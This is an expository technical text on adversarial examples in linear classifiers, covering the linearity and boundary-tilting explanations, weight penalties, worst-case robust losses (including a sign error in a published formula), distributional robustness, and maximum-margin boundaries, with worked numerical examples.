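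The success of a linear attack is only indirect evidence that networks behave linearly, because a gradient can also point in a useful direction on a curved surface. More direct evidence comes from a maxout network tested on a single image of a 4. As ε varied along the sign direction, the ten class scores changed in nearly straight segments and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε, which would not happen if adversarial examples lay in isolated pockets. Averaging twelve separately trained networks didn't help much. An attack on the whole group still caused 91.1 per cent errors, so the weakness was not specific to individual networks. Different models often made the same mistake on a perturbed digit. A radial-basis-function network, which responds only near certain points, was far less confident when wrong.

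The ratio of norms suggests why training on random noise failed. A maxout network trained with a random +ε or −ε added to every pixel misclassified 86.2 per cent of the attacked digits, and one trained with uniform noise misclassified 90.4 per cent. A network trained on adversarial examples misclassified 17.9 per cent.

Karpathy tested the linear case at a larger scale. He trained softmax regression directly on the pixels of 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, after shrinking them to 64 by 64. To make the model classify a photograph as "goldfish", he added a small multiple of the goldfish weights to it. The model classified only 3.0 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly, so the experiment shows that an attacker can control the output more than it shows that an attacker can damage a working classifier.

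His comparison of weight penalties is more informative. With a strong penalty, the weights looked smooth and accuracy was 1.6 per cent, but an image had to change noticeably before the model misclassified it. With a very weak penalty, accuracy was 2.8 per cent, and the model assigned 100 per cent confidence to the wrong class for altered images that looked almost identical to the originals. Both models had 12,288 inputs, so the number of features cannot explain the difference.

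### The distance between the class means

The product εmd gives the change in the score, but an attack succeeds only if that change exceeds the score the input had before. Fawzi and colleagues limit the average distance to the boundary for every linear classifier, however someone trained it. If the two classes are equally common and b = 0, the bound is

average ℓ2 distance ≤ ½‖μ₊ − μ₋‖₂ + 2MR

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the means of the two classes, R is the error rate, and M is the largest length an input can have.

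The proof starts with the distance of a correctly classified point from the decision boundary, which is y·(w·x)/‖w‖₂. The average of this expression over both classes is half of w·(μ₊ − μ₋)/‖w‖₂, which is at most ½‖μ₊ − μ₋‖₂ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The expression is negative for a misclassified point, but Fawzi and colleagues count that point's distance as positive. Correcting the sign adds twice the distance, which is at most 2M.

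An accurate linear classifier is therefore fragile whenever the class means are close together. This is common with photographs, because objects of one class vary so much in shape and position that the average image carries little information. The classifier of vertical and horizontal lines described earlier is an example. It relies on an extra brightness of +a or −a in every pixel, so the class means differ by 2a in each of d pixels and are 2√d·a apart. The average distance for an error-free linear classifier with b = 0 is then at most √d·a, and this classifier reaches that bound exactly. With 25 pixels and a = 0.01, the bound is 0.05.

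On real images, the error term can make the bound loose. For the digits 4 and 5, half the distance between the means was 0.14, and the linear support vector machine had an average distance of 0.08. The nearest training image of the other class was 0.72 away on average. With M = 1 and a training error of 4.8 per cent, the full bound is about 0.24. For airplanes and automobiles, half the distance between the means was 0.06, but the training error of 14.5 per cent adds 0.29. The resulting bound of 0.35 is close to the 0.39 between an image and its nearest neighbour in the other class. The measured distance was only 0.04, so the bound leaves most of the classifier's fragility unexplained.

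### The objection that the clean score also grows

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the linear explanation accounts for growth in the perturbation's effect but not in the clean score w·x. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions as the image grows, both quantities grow in proportion to d, and their ratio stays constant. For example, replacing each pixel with four copies, each with the original weight, quadruples both w·x and ‖w‖₁, so with b = 0 the ℓ∞ distance to the boundary does not change.

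They tested this on the digits 3 and 7, at the original 28 by 28 pixels and enlarged to 200 by 200, with a little noise added to both versions. A linear support vector machine had an error rate of 2.7 per cent at each size. Making it misclassify 99 per cent of the test digits took a perturbation of ℓ2 length 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Dividing by the square root of the number of pixels gives 0.164 and 0.155 per pixel, so the visible size of the perturbation hardly changed even though the large images had 51 times as many pixels.

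A linear model has no adversarial examples on some tasks. Tanay and Griffin constructed images of 100 by 100 pixels in which the left half was random noise and the right half was all black in one class and all white in the other. A support vector machine trained on these images learned weights near zero on the left and equal weights on the right. To reach the boundary, an image's right half must turn mid-grey, a change of 0.5 in each of 5,000 pixels. Continuing in the same direction produces a genuine image of the other class. This refutes the 2014 paper's strongest wording, that linear behaviour in high dimensions is "sufficient to cause" adversarial examples. The paper's weaker claim, that a linear model can have adversarial examples if it has enough inputs, still stands.

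The assumption that pixel and weight distributions stay the same also matters. In the line images, Fawzi and colleagues set the extra brightness to a = 0.1/√d, so each pixel carries a weaker signal as the image grows. The classifier still labels every image correctly because it adds up more pixels, and the ℓ2 distance from an image to the boundary stays at 0.1. The ℓ∞ distance equals a, which falls from 0.02 for 5 by 5 images to 0.002 for 50 by 50 images. A linear classifier becomes more fragile when it gains accuracy from many individually weak features and the attacker may change all of them, not simply because the picture is larger.

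The two papers also disagree about what the attack on the digits 3 and 7 shows. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that the perturbation had no recognisable connection with the two digits. Tanay and Griffin thought it looked like an average 3 minus an average 7. They were not surprised that such a large, visible change fools a simple classifier, and doubted that it explains why imperceptible noise-like patterns fool GoogLeNet. Part of the disagreement is over whether a change that moves an image towards the other class should count as adversarial. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) makes this distinction precise by using a second linear classifier to define the true labels and counting only attacks that leave the true label unchanged. The extra error then rises more slowly with the budget, though the overall behaviour is the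 same.

### A tilted boundary

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each input to the closer class mean. Its boundary bisects the line between the means at a right angle, and its weight vector points from one mean to the other. Another linear classifier may have a weight vector at an angle θ to that line. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, a later article by Tanay, derives the effect of this tilt for two classes of equal size:

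average signed distance = ½‖μ₊ − μ₋‖₂ · cos θ

Misclassified points count as negative distances in this average. The same average appears in the proof of Fawzi and colleagues' bound, before they use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to replace cos θ with its largest value, 1. If the means are 10 apart, a boundary along their perpendicular bisector is 5 from each mean. A boundary through the same midpoint but tilted about 84 degrees, so that cos θ = 0.1, is only 0.5 from each.

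A tilt this large doesn't have to reduce accuracy. Suppose the class means are (5, 0) and (−5, 0), and the second feature is zero in all the data. With w = (cos θ, sin θ) and b = 0, each data point's score is x₁·cos θ. Its sign is the same for every θ below 90 degrees, so all these classifiers make the same predictions on the data. But at cos θ = 0.1, an attacker can move the point (5, 0) to the boundary at (4.95, −0.4975). Nearly all of the change is in the second feature, which doesn't vary in the training or test data.

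In practice a direction usually has a little variance. Tanay and Griffin calculate how many predictions change as the boundary tilts, assuming the data follow a normal distribution. When the variance along the tilting direction is a millionth of the variance across it, increasing the tilt from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2 per cent of the predictions. If the tilting direction is at a right angle to the line between the means, the same increase brings the boundary to less than a sixth of its previous distance from them.

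### Overfitting and the weight penalty

The geometry allows the boundary to tilt but does not explain why training would tilt it. Tanay and Griffin suspected overfitting. To test this, they replaced 5 per cent of the half-noise images with pure noise, on which no classifier can do better than chance, then trained one support vector machine with a weight penalty and one without. They made a similar comparison on the digits 3 and 7, using seven penalty strengths.

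| Task | Weight penalty | Tilt | cos θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-noise images, 5% corrupted | well chosen | 2.9° | 0.999 |
| Half-noise images, 5% corrupted | none | 87.3° | 0.047 |
| Digits 3 and 7 | strongest | 4.3° | 0.997 |
| Digits 3 and 7 | weakest | 82.8° | 0.125 |

Without a penalty, the machine reached zero training error on the first task, so it had separated even the meaningless images. Its boundary was about twenty times closer to the class means than the bisecting boundary was. Although the classifier was linear, the perturbations that fooled it were barely visible and looked like noise, as they do for GoogLeNet. With a penalty, the training error was 2.2 per cent and the adversarial examples were very weak.

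The result on the digits was less simple. As the penalty weakened from its strongest setting, the boundary first tilted along directions in which the images vary a lot, and test error fell, reaching its minimum at an intermediate penalty. As the penalty weakened further, the boundary tilted along directions of low variance, training error approached zero, and test error rose. A well-chosen penalty avoids this later tilt, but the earlier tilt is needed for better accuracy.

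*A New Angle on L2 Regularization* explains how the penalty controls the angle. Let D(x) be the signed distance of a training point from the boundary, positive on the correct side. The hinge loss is then

max(0, 1 − ‖w‖₂·D(x))

A strong penalty keeps ‖w‖₂ so small that ‖w‖₂·D(x) is below 1 for every point. Each point then has a hinge loss of 1 − ‖w‖₂·D(x), so the average loss falls as the average signed distance rises, which pulls θ towards zero. With a weak penalty, ‖w‖₂ can become large. Points clearly on the correct side then have no loss, and training tilts the boundary to fit the few on the wrong side. The logistic loss behaves the same way at both extremes. In the article's tests of 81 penalty strengths for each pair of MNIST digits, the average distance was largest under strong penalties, and training error was smallest under weak ones. The tilt also depended on the task. The digits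 7 and 9, which are hard to separate, led to stronger adversarial examples than 0 and 1.

The penalty protects the original pixels only if training uses them in their original units. Suppose preprocessing divides feature j by its standard deviation s_j, and the classifier learns a weight v_j for the result. The weight on the original feature is then v_j/s_j. If s_j is 0.001, a modest v_j of 0.1 becomes a weight of 100, but the penalty applies only to the 0.1. Tanay and Griffin rescaled each pixel this way on the digits 3 and 7 and chose the penalty that gave the best accuracy. Test error was 1.2 per cent, slightly better than before, but the tilt was 85.5 degrees, and changing pixels at the edge of the image, away from the digit, could flip the class. A related method, PCA whitening, rescales combinations of pixels instead of single ones. It gave a test error of 1.5 per cent and a boundary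 so close that a perturbation of about 10^(−18) crossed it. Rounding errors had left traces of variance in directions that should have had none, and the rescaling magnified them. Any disturbance, random or deliberate, could change that classifier's answers, and this could not be detected from its test error.

### What each account explains

Both accounts describe parts of one fraction. For classes of equal size and any norm, the average signed distance to the boundary is

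½ · w·(μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖w‖*

The linear explanation concerns the denominator, which is the most that a perturbation of size one can change the score. It explains why worst-case perturbations are so much more effective than noise, and why a single gradient step is often enough to find one. It does not predict which classifiers are fragile, because it leaves out the numerator. Tilt reduces the numerator relative to ‖w‖₂, which explains how two linear classifiers with the same inputs and similar accuracy can differ greatly in robustness. Karpathy's ImageNet models fit this pattern, though he did not measure their angles.

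A classifier can be fragile even without a tilt. In the line images, the difference between the class means is the same in every pixel, and so are the classifier's weights, so the angle θ is zero. Yet a change of 0.01 per pixel is enough to make the classifier fail. Tanay and Griffin allow for such cases and, like Fawzi and colleagues, attribute them to the limits of linear models. A weight penalty can't help here, because no error-free linear boundary lies farther from the images.

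Tanay and Griffin only hypothesized that overfitting causes a curved version of the same tilt in deep networks. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* tested the remedy on LeNet, a small network that recognizes digits. Raising the weight penalty from 0.0001 to 0.1 cut test error from 1.6 to 1.2 per cent, and the perturbations needed to fool the network became larger and easier to interpret. The finding about perturbations was based on one example of each digit, and the penalty seems to help less as models become more nonlinear, according to the article.

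The role of dimension is still in dispute. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that the ℓ1 norm of the gradient grows as √d in many common networks before training. The reason is visible in a single linear unit, whose starting weights are random and typically proportional in size to 1/√d. The terms of w·x largely cancel, so the clean score stays about the same size as d grows, while ‖w‖₁ grows as √d. Tanay and Griffin's objection does not apply to this case, because the weights shrink as d grows and are unrelated to the image.

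Training can change how input dimension affects vulnerability. *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019) enlarged MNIST digits from 28 to as many as 112 pixels across and found that a weight penalty adjusted for input size largely removed the effect of dimension. In a test on networks with two hidden layers, however, robustness still fell as image size grew. Such results hold only for the models tested. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), which attacks a set of models at four resolutions, notes that theory makes predictions about every possible classifier and that no experiment can test every classifier. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) rejects both linearity and tilt as the critical factor and points instead to the dimension of the set of inputs that a network assigns to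 a class.

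## Training a linear classifier for the worst case

A weight penalty can make a linear classifier harder to fool, but its strength does not correspond directly to an attacker's budget. Adversarial training uses the budget directly by fitting the model to the worst perturbed version of each training point within that budget. For a linear classifier, a formula gives the loss at this worst version, so training does not have to run an attack.

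### The robust losses

Within a budget of ε, the most damaging perturbation lowers y·f(x) by ε‖w‖*. Substituting the lower value into the two standard losses gives their worst-case versions:

- Robust logistic loss: log(1 + exp(−y·f(x) + ε‖w‖*))
- Robust hinge loss: max(0, 1 − y·f(x) + ε‖w‖*)

As before, ‖w‖* is ‖w‖₁ for an ℓ∞ budget and ‖w‖₂ for an ℓ2 budget.

Both losses are convex in w and b. The term −y·f(x) is linear in w and b, and every norm is convex, so −y·f(x) + ε‖w‖* is convex. The functions log(1 + e^t) and max(0, 1 + t) are convex and nondecreasing in t, so applying either one to this expression gives a convex loss. Averaging over the training points preserves convexity.

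The ℓ1 norm has a kink wherever a weight is zero, so training follows a subgradient, which is a slope that still gives a valid lower bound at a kink. Let s be a subgradient of ‖w‖*. For the ℓ1 norm, s is the vector of signs of the weights, and for the ℓ2 norm it is w/‖w‖₂. Let p = σ(−y·f(x) + ε‖w‖*), the probability that the model gives to the wrong label under attack. A step of size η on one point is then

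w ← w + η·p·(y·x − ε·s)

b ← b + η·p·y

For the hinge loss, p is 1 if the robust loss is positive and 0 otherwise. Since y·x − ε·s equals y times the perturbed input x − y·ε·s, the step is an ordinary training step on the perturbed input.

Take w = (3, −4), b = 0, x = (2, 0.25) and y = +1 again, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. The score is 5. The attack moves x to (1.5, 0.75) and lowers the score by 3.5, to 1.5, so p = σ(−1.5) = 0.182. A gradient step with η = 1 changes w to (3.27, −3.86) and b to 0.18. This raises the worst-case score to 2.20 and lowers the robust logistic loss from 0.201 to 0.106.

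When a weight is exactly zero, *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) sets the corresponding entry of s to zero, as the PyTorch library does. The kink can still cause trouble when a weight is close to zero. Suppose a feature is zero in every training input, so its weight is useless, and the weight is currently 0.01. A step of 0.09 towards zero overshoots to −0.08, which increases the norm, and a similar step later brings the weight back.

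Convexity does not guarantee fast training. For any ε above zero and any number of steps, Feng and Paudice construct a dataset on which the loss of gradient descent with a constant step size, after that many steps, still exceeds its minimum by an amount that depends only on ε. The loss also rises infinitely often, whereas in ordinary logistic regression on separable data it eventually falls at every step. On any fixed dataset whose classes remain separable under attack, the robust loss approaches its minimum at a rate of about 1/t after t steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

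### A sign error in the printed formula

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* gives the robust logistic loss for an ℓ∞ budget as

log(1 + exp(y(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x − b)))

The printed formula is correct for y = +1. For y = −1, the exponent becomes f(x) − ε‖w‖₁, so the norm lowers the loss when it should raise it. For a point with label −1, score −5, ‖w‖₁ = 7 and ε = 0.5, the correct loss is log(1 + e^(−1.5)) = 0.201. The printed formula gives log(1 + e^(−8.5)) = 0.0002, which is lower than the loss without an attack, 0.007.

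The error comes from an earlier step in the derivation, which takes the sign of the gradient to be −sign(w) for every point, though this is true only for points labelled +1. Adding −ε·sign(w) to every input lowers every score, which reduces the loss on points labelled −1. The printed formula is also not convex, since with x = 0, b = 0 and y = −1 it becomes log(1 + exp(−ε‖w‖₁)), which peaks at w = 0.

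The correction is to apply y to the score alone, as Feng and Paudice do. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version, that for any convex loss of a linear score, the worst value within the budget occurs when the score shifts by either +ε‖w‖* or −ε‖w‖*. For classification losses, the worst shift is the one that lowers y·f(x). The slip is easy to make. An appendix to *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees* (Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos, 2024) contains its mirror image, in which the norm lowers the loss of the positive class.

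### A norm inside the loss

The robust logistic loss resembles ordinary logistic loss with an ℓ1 weight penalty, ε‖w‖₁, but the norm is inside the logarithm. The two losses therefore behave differently as the weights grow. The point in the example above is 0.714 from the boundary in ℓ∞ distance, and tripling w does not change that distance.

| | w = (3, −4) | w = (9, −12) |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 5 | 15 |
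| ‖w‖₁ | 7 | 21 |
| Ordinary logistic loss | 0.007 | 0.0000003 |
| Robust logistic loss, ε = 0.5 | 0.201 | 0.011 |
| Outside penalty, 0.5‖w‖₁ | 3.5 | 10.5 |
| Robust logistic loss, ε = 1 | 2.13 | 6.00 |

With ε = 0.5, the attacker cannot reach the boundary, so larger weights make the model more confident even at the attacked point. The robust loss falls almost to zero, while the outside penalty triples. With ε = 1, the attacker can cross the boundary, and larger weights increase the loss from the resulting mistake.

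The slope of the robust loss with respect to the norm is ε·p. Training therefore acts like a weight penalty that weakens as the model gets better at withstanding the attack. In the example with ε = 0.5, the penalty's strength is 0.091 at the original weights and 0.005 after tripling them, while a penalty added outside the loss stays at 0.5. With the hinge loss, the norm has no effect here because the worst-case score of 1.5 is above 1.

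Goodfellow and his co-authors therefore considered ℓ1 weight decay, their name for the outside penalty, more pessimistic than adversarial training. They added that if a model already underfits, its predictions may never become confident enough for the norm term to fade, and adversarial training then makes the underfitting worse. On MNIST digits, they successfully trained maxout networks using adversarial training with ε = 0.25. An ℓ1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the training error above 5 per cent, and smaller coefficients brought no benefit. The two methods thus need very different settings in a deep network, where the formula for the linear case no longer applies.

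*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) argues that weight decay is sounder than adversarial training for linear models because it remains stable at any strength. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attack moves every point a distance ε towards the wrong side of the decision boundary, whereas weight decay changes how steeply the loss responds to distance from the boundary. The two methods can complement each other when ε is small.

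A short calculation shows how adversarial training fails when the budget is too large. If the two classes are equally common, the average of y·f(x) is ½w·(μ₊ − μ₋), the numerator of the average signed distance to the boundary. The average worst-case score is therefore at most

(½‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ − ε)·‖w‖*

where the distance between the means is in the norm of the budget. If ε is at least half that distance, the average worst-case score cannot be positive. Both losses are convex, so the average loss is then at least the loss at a score of zero, and w = 0 with b = 0 achieves exactly that. Training returns a classifier that ignores its input.

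This happens at small budgets on some of the tasks described above. In the images of vertical and horizontal lines, the class means differ by 0.02 in every pixel, so an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 is enough. For images of the digits 4 and 5, scaled to length 1, half the ℓ2 distance between the class means was 0.14. A squared weight penalty also shrinks the weights, but as the penalty grows, the weights still point from one class mean towards the other, so the classifier keeps some accuracy.

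Below this limit, an ℓ∞ budget removes weak features one at a time. At the minimum of the robust logistic loss, a feature has a nonzero weight only if its class means differ by 2ε. Features with a smaller difference get zero weight. Each point counts toward these means in proportion to its p, so the points that the model handles worst under attack count most.

### One budget for the whole training set

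The outside penalty also has an exact worst-case meaning, but for a different attacker. In the theorem that Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, prove, the attacker has a single budget c for all n training points together. If no hyperplane separates the training data, then for every w and b

max over ‖δ₁‖ + … + ‖δ_n‖ ≤ c of the summed hinge losses = summed hinge losses without attack + c‖w‖*

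A support vector machine with a norm penalty therefore minimises the worst loss this attacker can cause. The usual penalty squares the norm, but Xu and colleagues note that changing the constant c makes the two versions equivalent.

The proof starts from the fact that moving point i by δ_i raises its hinge loss by at most ‖w‖*·‖δ_i‖, so a total budget of c raises the total loss by at most c‖w‖*. The attacker reaches that maximum by using the whole budget on one misclassified point, whose hinge loss rises in direct proportion to the distance moved. Non-separable data always contain such a point, whatever the weights. If the data are separable, every point may have a score well above 1, and the attacker must use some of the budget to bring a score down to 1 before the hinge loss begins to rise. In that case, c‖w‖* is only an upper bound on the increase.

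When each point has its own budget, the attacker can maximise each loss independently. The maximum total loss is therefore the sum of the maximum losses at each point, and each point's norm term stays inside that point's loss. Suppose ‖w‖* = 1 and three points have y·f(x) equal to −0.5, 1.2 and 4.

| Attacker's budget | Hinge losses of the three points | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5, 0, 0 | 1.5 |
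| 1 in total | 2.5, 0, 0 | 2.5 |
| 1 for each point | 2.5, 0.8, 0 | 3.3 |
| 3 in total | 4.5, 0, 0 | 4.5 |

The last three totals always come in this order, because each attacker can do everything the previous one can. This order also reconciles two remarks that seem to conflict. Xu and colleagues call separate budgets overly conservative because they compare a budget of c for each point with a budget of c for the whole set. Goodfellow and his co-authors call the outside penalty more pessimistic because they add ε‖w‖₁ to the average loss, which adds nε‖w‖₁ to the sum and so corresponds to a shared budget of nε.

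The shared budget is a poor description of an attacker who alters inputs to a deployed classifier, because attacking one input does not use up the budget for the next. It describes noise better, and Xu and colleagues use it to explain an earlier observation that ordinary regularised classifiers often do better than classifiers trained with separate budgets when the disturbance is neutral noise. They also propose setting c from data, for example by splitting the training set in half and treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other. The direction and size of the differences between the halves then suggest a norm and a penalty strength.

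### Distributional robustness

For logistic regression, if the attacker must move whole training points within a shared budget, the worst-case loss is not quite equal to the ordinary loss plus a penalty on ‖w‖*. The logistic loss always rises by less than ‖w‖* per unit of distance a point moves, though it comes close for badly misclassified points. The two are equal if the attacker can split a training point and move only part of its probability.

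This is the idea of Wasserstein distributional robustness. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must travel to turn one into the other. Let the attacker choose any distribution within a distance ρ of the training data, without changing labels or respecting limits on the inputs. The worst expected logistic loss is then

average logistic loss on the training data + ρ‖w‖*

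The logistic loss changes by at most ‖w‖* per unit of distance, so the expected loss can't exceed this value. The attacker can approach it by moving a very small share of the probability very far. In the example with a score of 5, ‖w‖₁ = 7 and ρ = 0.5, the attacker has these options among others:

| Share moved | Distance moved | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.5 | 0.201 |
| One tenth | 5 | 3.006 |
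| One hundredth | 50 | 3.457 |
| Limit as the share shrinks | unbounded | 3.507 |

The first row is the robust logistic loss, and the limit is the ordinary loss of 0.007 plus the outside penalty of 3.5. The norm appears inside the loss when the greatest distance that any probability may move is limited, and outside it when only the average distance is limited. The argument also holds for separable data, because individual moves can be any length. But if the features are pixels with values between 0 and 1, a move of 50 is impossible, so the outside penalty overstates the risk by accounting for inputs that cannot exist.

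Distributional robustness also helps explain why weight penalties help on new data when there is no attacker. Xu and colleagues treat the test set as a disturbed copy of the training set. If the total disturbance is small, the penalty limits how much larger the summed hinge loss can be on the test set than on the training set. The usual statistical explanation of regularisation depends on how many classifiers the training method could have chosen, but this bound does not.

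### Squared loss, lasso and ridge

Squared loss makes the comparison with standard penalties especially clear. Ribeiro and colleagues study linear regression, which predicts a number y from w·x. The attacker can always push the prediction further from y, so the robust loss is

(|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖*)² = (y − w·x)² + 2ε‖w‖*·|y − w·x| + ε²‖w‖*²

Lasso, a common regression method, adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the average squared error, and ridge regression adds a multiple of ‖w‖₂². The expansion contains both kinds of term, but its middle term also depends on the error. If the targets are positive and the weights are small enough, no prediction exceeds its target, so the absolute value is unnecessary. If the features also average zero, the average of y − w·x is the average target. The middle term then becomes an ordinary norm penalty, so ℓ∞ adversarial training gives the same solution as lasso for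 some penalty strength, and ℓ2 adversarial training the same as ridge.

ℓ∞ adversarial training and lasso gave almost indistinguishable coefficients on data from 442 diabetes patients with ten measurements each as the budget or penalty varied, and both set some coefficients to zero. ℓ2 adversarial training resembled ridge regression until the budget became large. In *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022) found that all the ℓ2 coefficients collapsed to zero at a budget of about 0.3, while ridge regression's shrank gradually. The later paper proves that zero weights are optimal exactly when the budget ε is at least ‖Σy_i·x_i‖/Σ|y_i|. With equal numbers of +1 and −1 labels, this threshold is half the distance between the class means, the same as for the logistic and hinge losses.

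The 2022 paper also shows that the resulting method depends on how the budget is grouped. Using a separate budget for each training point gives adversarial training, while using a separate ℓ2 budget for each feature, covering its values at all the training points, gives square-root lasso. Square-root lasso minimises the length of the vector of errors plus ε‖w‖₁, so the norm of w is outside the error term.

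When there are more features than training points, adversarial training with a small budget differs from lasso and ridge regression. Many weight vectors can then fit the data exactly, and the one with the smallest norm is called the minimum-norm interpolator. Ridge regression reaches the minimum-ℓ2-norm interpolator only in the limit as its penalty goes to zero. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that adversarial training returns the interpolator with the smallest ‖w‖* for every budget up to a positive threshold, provided that no training input is a linear combination of the others.

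A single training point shows why the adversarially trained solution changes abruptly as ε grows. Let x have ℓ2 length 1, with y = 1 and w = a·x. Adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of ε minimises (|1 − a| + ε|a|)². Between a = 0 and a = 1, the expression in brackets has a constant slope of ε − 1, so the minimum is at a = 1, an exact fit, for any ε below 1, and at a = 0 for any ε above 1. Ridge regression minimises (1 − a)² + λa², which gives a = 1/(1 + λ), so it fits exactly only when λ = 0. With ε = 0.9, adversarial training still gives a = 1, while ridge regression with λ = 0.9 gives a ≈ 0.53.

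With n training points, the threshold is 1/(n·‖α‖_∞), where α has one entry per training point and maximises Σα_i·y_i subject to ‖Σα_i·x_i‖ ≤ 1 in the budget's norm. The threshold grew with the number of features in most of the experiments, so the interpolator became optimal against larger perturbations. This protection applies only to attacks measured in the matching norm. For an interpolator that minimises the ℓ2 norm, the corresponding bound on the damage from an ℓ∞ attack grows with the square root of the number of features.

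Fitting the training data exactly is not always desirable. When Ribeiro and colleagues predicted a trait of wheat from 1,000 genetic features, well-tuned lasso and ℓ∞ adversarial training clearly outperformed the minimum-ℓ1 interpolator, though the gap closed as they added features. They also found that the best training budget did not always equal the attack's budget at test time. ℓ∞ adversarial training has a practical advantage over lasso because a suitable budget does not depend on the amount of noise in the targets. If the noise is ten times larger, the recommended lasso penalty is also ten times larger, but the recommended budget stays the same.

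### A comparison on digits and photographs

Bertolace and colleagues tested a related method that trains linear classifiers without adversarial examples. It limits ‖w‖₁ to 1, counting b as one of the weights, and minimises the average of max(0, 2 − y·f(x)/ε). An ℓ∞ perturbation of size at most ε can then change the score by at most ε, so every point that the attacker could flip has a loss of at least 1. The training problem is a linear program, so standard software can find the exact minimum.

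The method is close to training with the robust hinge loss. Dividing w and b by ε turns its margin-based loss into max(0, 2 − y·f(x)) and the limit on the norm into 1/ε. The robust hinge loss is max(0, 1 − y·f(x) + ε‖w‖₁), and the new limit keeps the last term at most 1. The losses agree when b is zero and the norm is at its limit. Otherwise, the margin-based loss is at least as large.

The experiments used two pairs of MNIST digits, 0/1 and 3/8, and two pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, airplane/dog and cat/dog. The rival methods were ordinary training and three forms of adversarial training. One used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and another used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several smaller sign steps and returns to the permitted region after each. The third was TRADES, which balances ordinary errors against errors on points near the boundary. Bertolace and colleagues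 then measured accuracy on attacked test images:

- On 0/1, the margin-based method and FGSM training both did very well, with FGSM training slightly ahead under stronger attacks.
- On 3/8, the margin-based method did clearly better than the other adversarial training methods.
- On airplane/dog, it did better than all the rivals.
- On cat/dog, it did better than ordinary training, which was no better than chance even without an attack.

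These results are limited evidence about the methods' objectives. For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the exact worst case, and PGD finds the same one if it takes enough steps. With the same loss, both forms of training therefore have the same minimum, and any gap between them comes from the optimiser or from too few PGD steps. The FGSM and PGD models had only ten passes through the data, with one random seed, while the linear program was solved exactly. Running the gradient methods to convergence would show how much of the linear program's advantage remains.

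Bertolace and colleagues also measured resistance to random perturbations with a procedure called RoMA. Higher scores mean that random changes within the budget cause fewer mistakes. The table gives the average scores in per cent.

| Task | Training | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0/1 | Ordinary | 99.95 | 99.95 | 99.94 | 99.94 |
| 0/1 | Margin-based | 99.91 | 99.85 | 99.19 | 99.52 |
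| 3/8 | Ordinary | 96.74 | 96.70 | 96.67 | 96.64 |
| 3/8 | Margin-based | 95.96 | 92.05 | 85.61 | 85.99 |
| Airplane/dog | Ordinary | 68.73 | 68.73 | 68.72 | 68.69 |
| Airplane/dog | Margin-based | 83.01 | 79.00 | 76.86 | 71.58 |
| Cat/dog | Ordinary | 51.70 | 51.72 | 51.74 | 51.74 |
| Cat/dog | Margin-based | 61.21 | 58.13 | 57.07 | 56.21 |

The ordinary classifiers' scores barely change as the budget grows, because random changes mostly cancel out, so these scores are almost useless for judging worst-case robustness. On 3/8, the margin-based classifier scores about 11 points lower than the ordinary one at ε = 0.15, although it did better under attack. Its scores have a standard deviation of 33 points across images, close to the 35 points expected if every image scored either 0 or 100. Most of the shortfall therefore probably comes from images that the classifier gets wrong with or without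 noise, which suggests that training for a larger budget reduced its ordinary accuracy.

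## Which separating boundary training selects

Hyperplanes that separate the same training data can lie at very different distances from the points. A support vector machine is trained explicitly to maximise this margin. In logistic regression without a weight penalty, the path of gradient descent determines which hyperplane is selected.

### The largest margin in each norm

For a budget in a given norm, the safest hyperplane for the training data is the one with the largest margin in that norm, that is, the largest value of

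min over i of y_i·f(x_i) / ‖w‖*

With w and b scaled so that the smallest y·f(x) is 1, the task is to find the w with the smallest dual norm that satisfies y_i·f(x_i) ≥ 1 at every training point, which gives a different problem for each norm:

- For an ℓ2 budget, minimise ‖w‖₂. This is the hard-margin support vector machine, which allows no training point to fall short of 1.
- For an ℓ∞ budget, minimise ‖w‖₁. This is the ℓ1-norm support vector machine, a linear program. Its name refers to the norm of the weights, not to the norm of the attack.
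- For an ℓ1 budget, minimise ‖w‖_∞, which is also a linear program.

An example with two training points shows how much the norm matters. The point u has label +1 and −u has label −1. The first entry of u is 1 and each of its other 10,000 entries is 0.02, so its squared length is 1 + 10,000 · 0.0004 = 5. By symmetry the best b is zero, so both points lie at distance w·u/‖w‖* from the boundary.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w·u/‖w‖₂ is at most ‖u‖₂, with equality when w points along u. The standard support vector machine therefore takes w = u, up to scale, and has an ℓ2 margin of √5 ≈ 2.236. But ‖u‖₁ is 201, so its ℓ∞ margin is only 5/201, about 0.025. A classifier that uses the first feature alone has a margin of 1 in both norms. No linear classifier has a larger ℓ∞ margin here, because w·u is at most ‖w‖₁ times the largest entry of u, which is 1.

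| Weights | ℓ∞ margin | ℓ2 margin | ℓ1 margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along u (standard SVM) | 0.025 | 2.236 | 5 |
| First feature only (ℓ1-norm SVM) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All weights equal | 0.020 | 2.010 | 201 |

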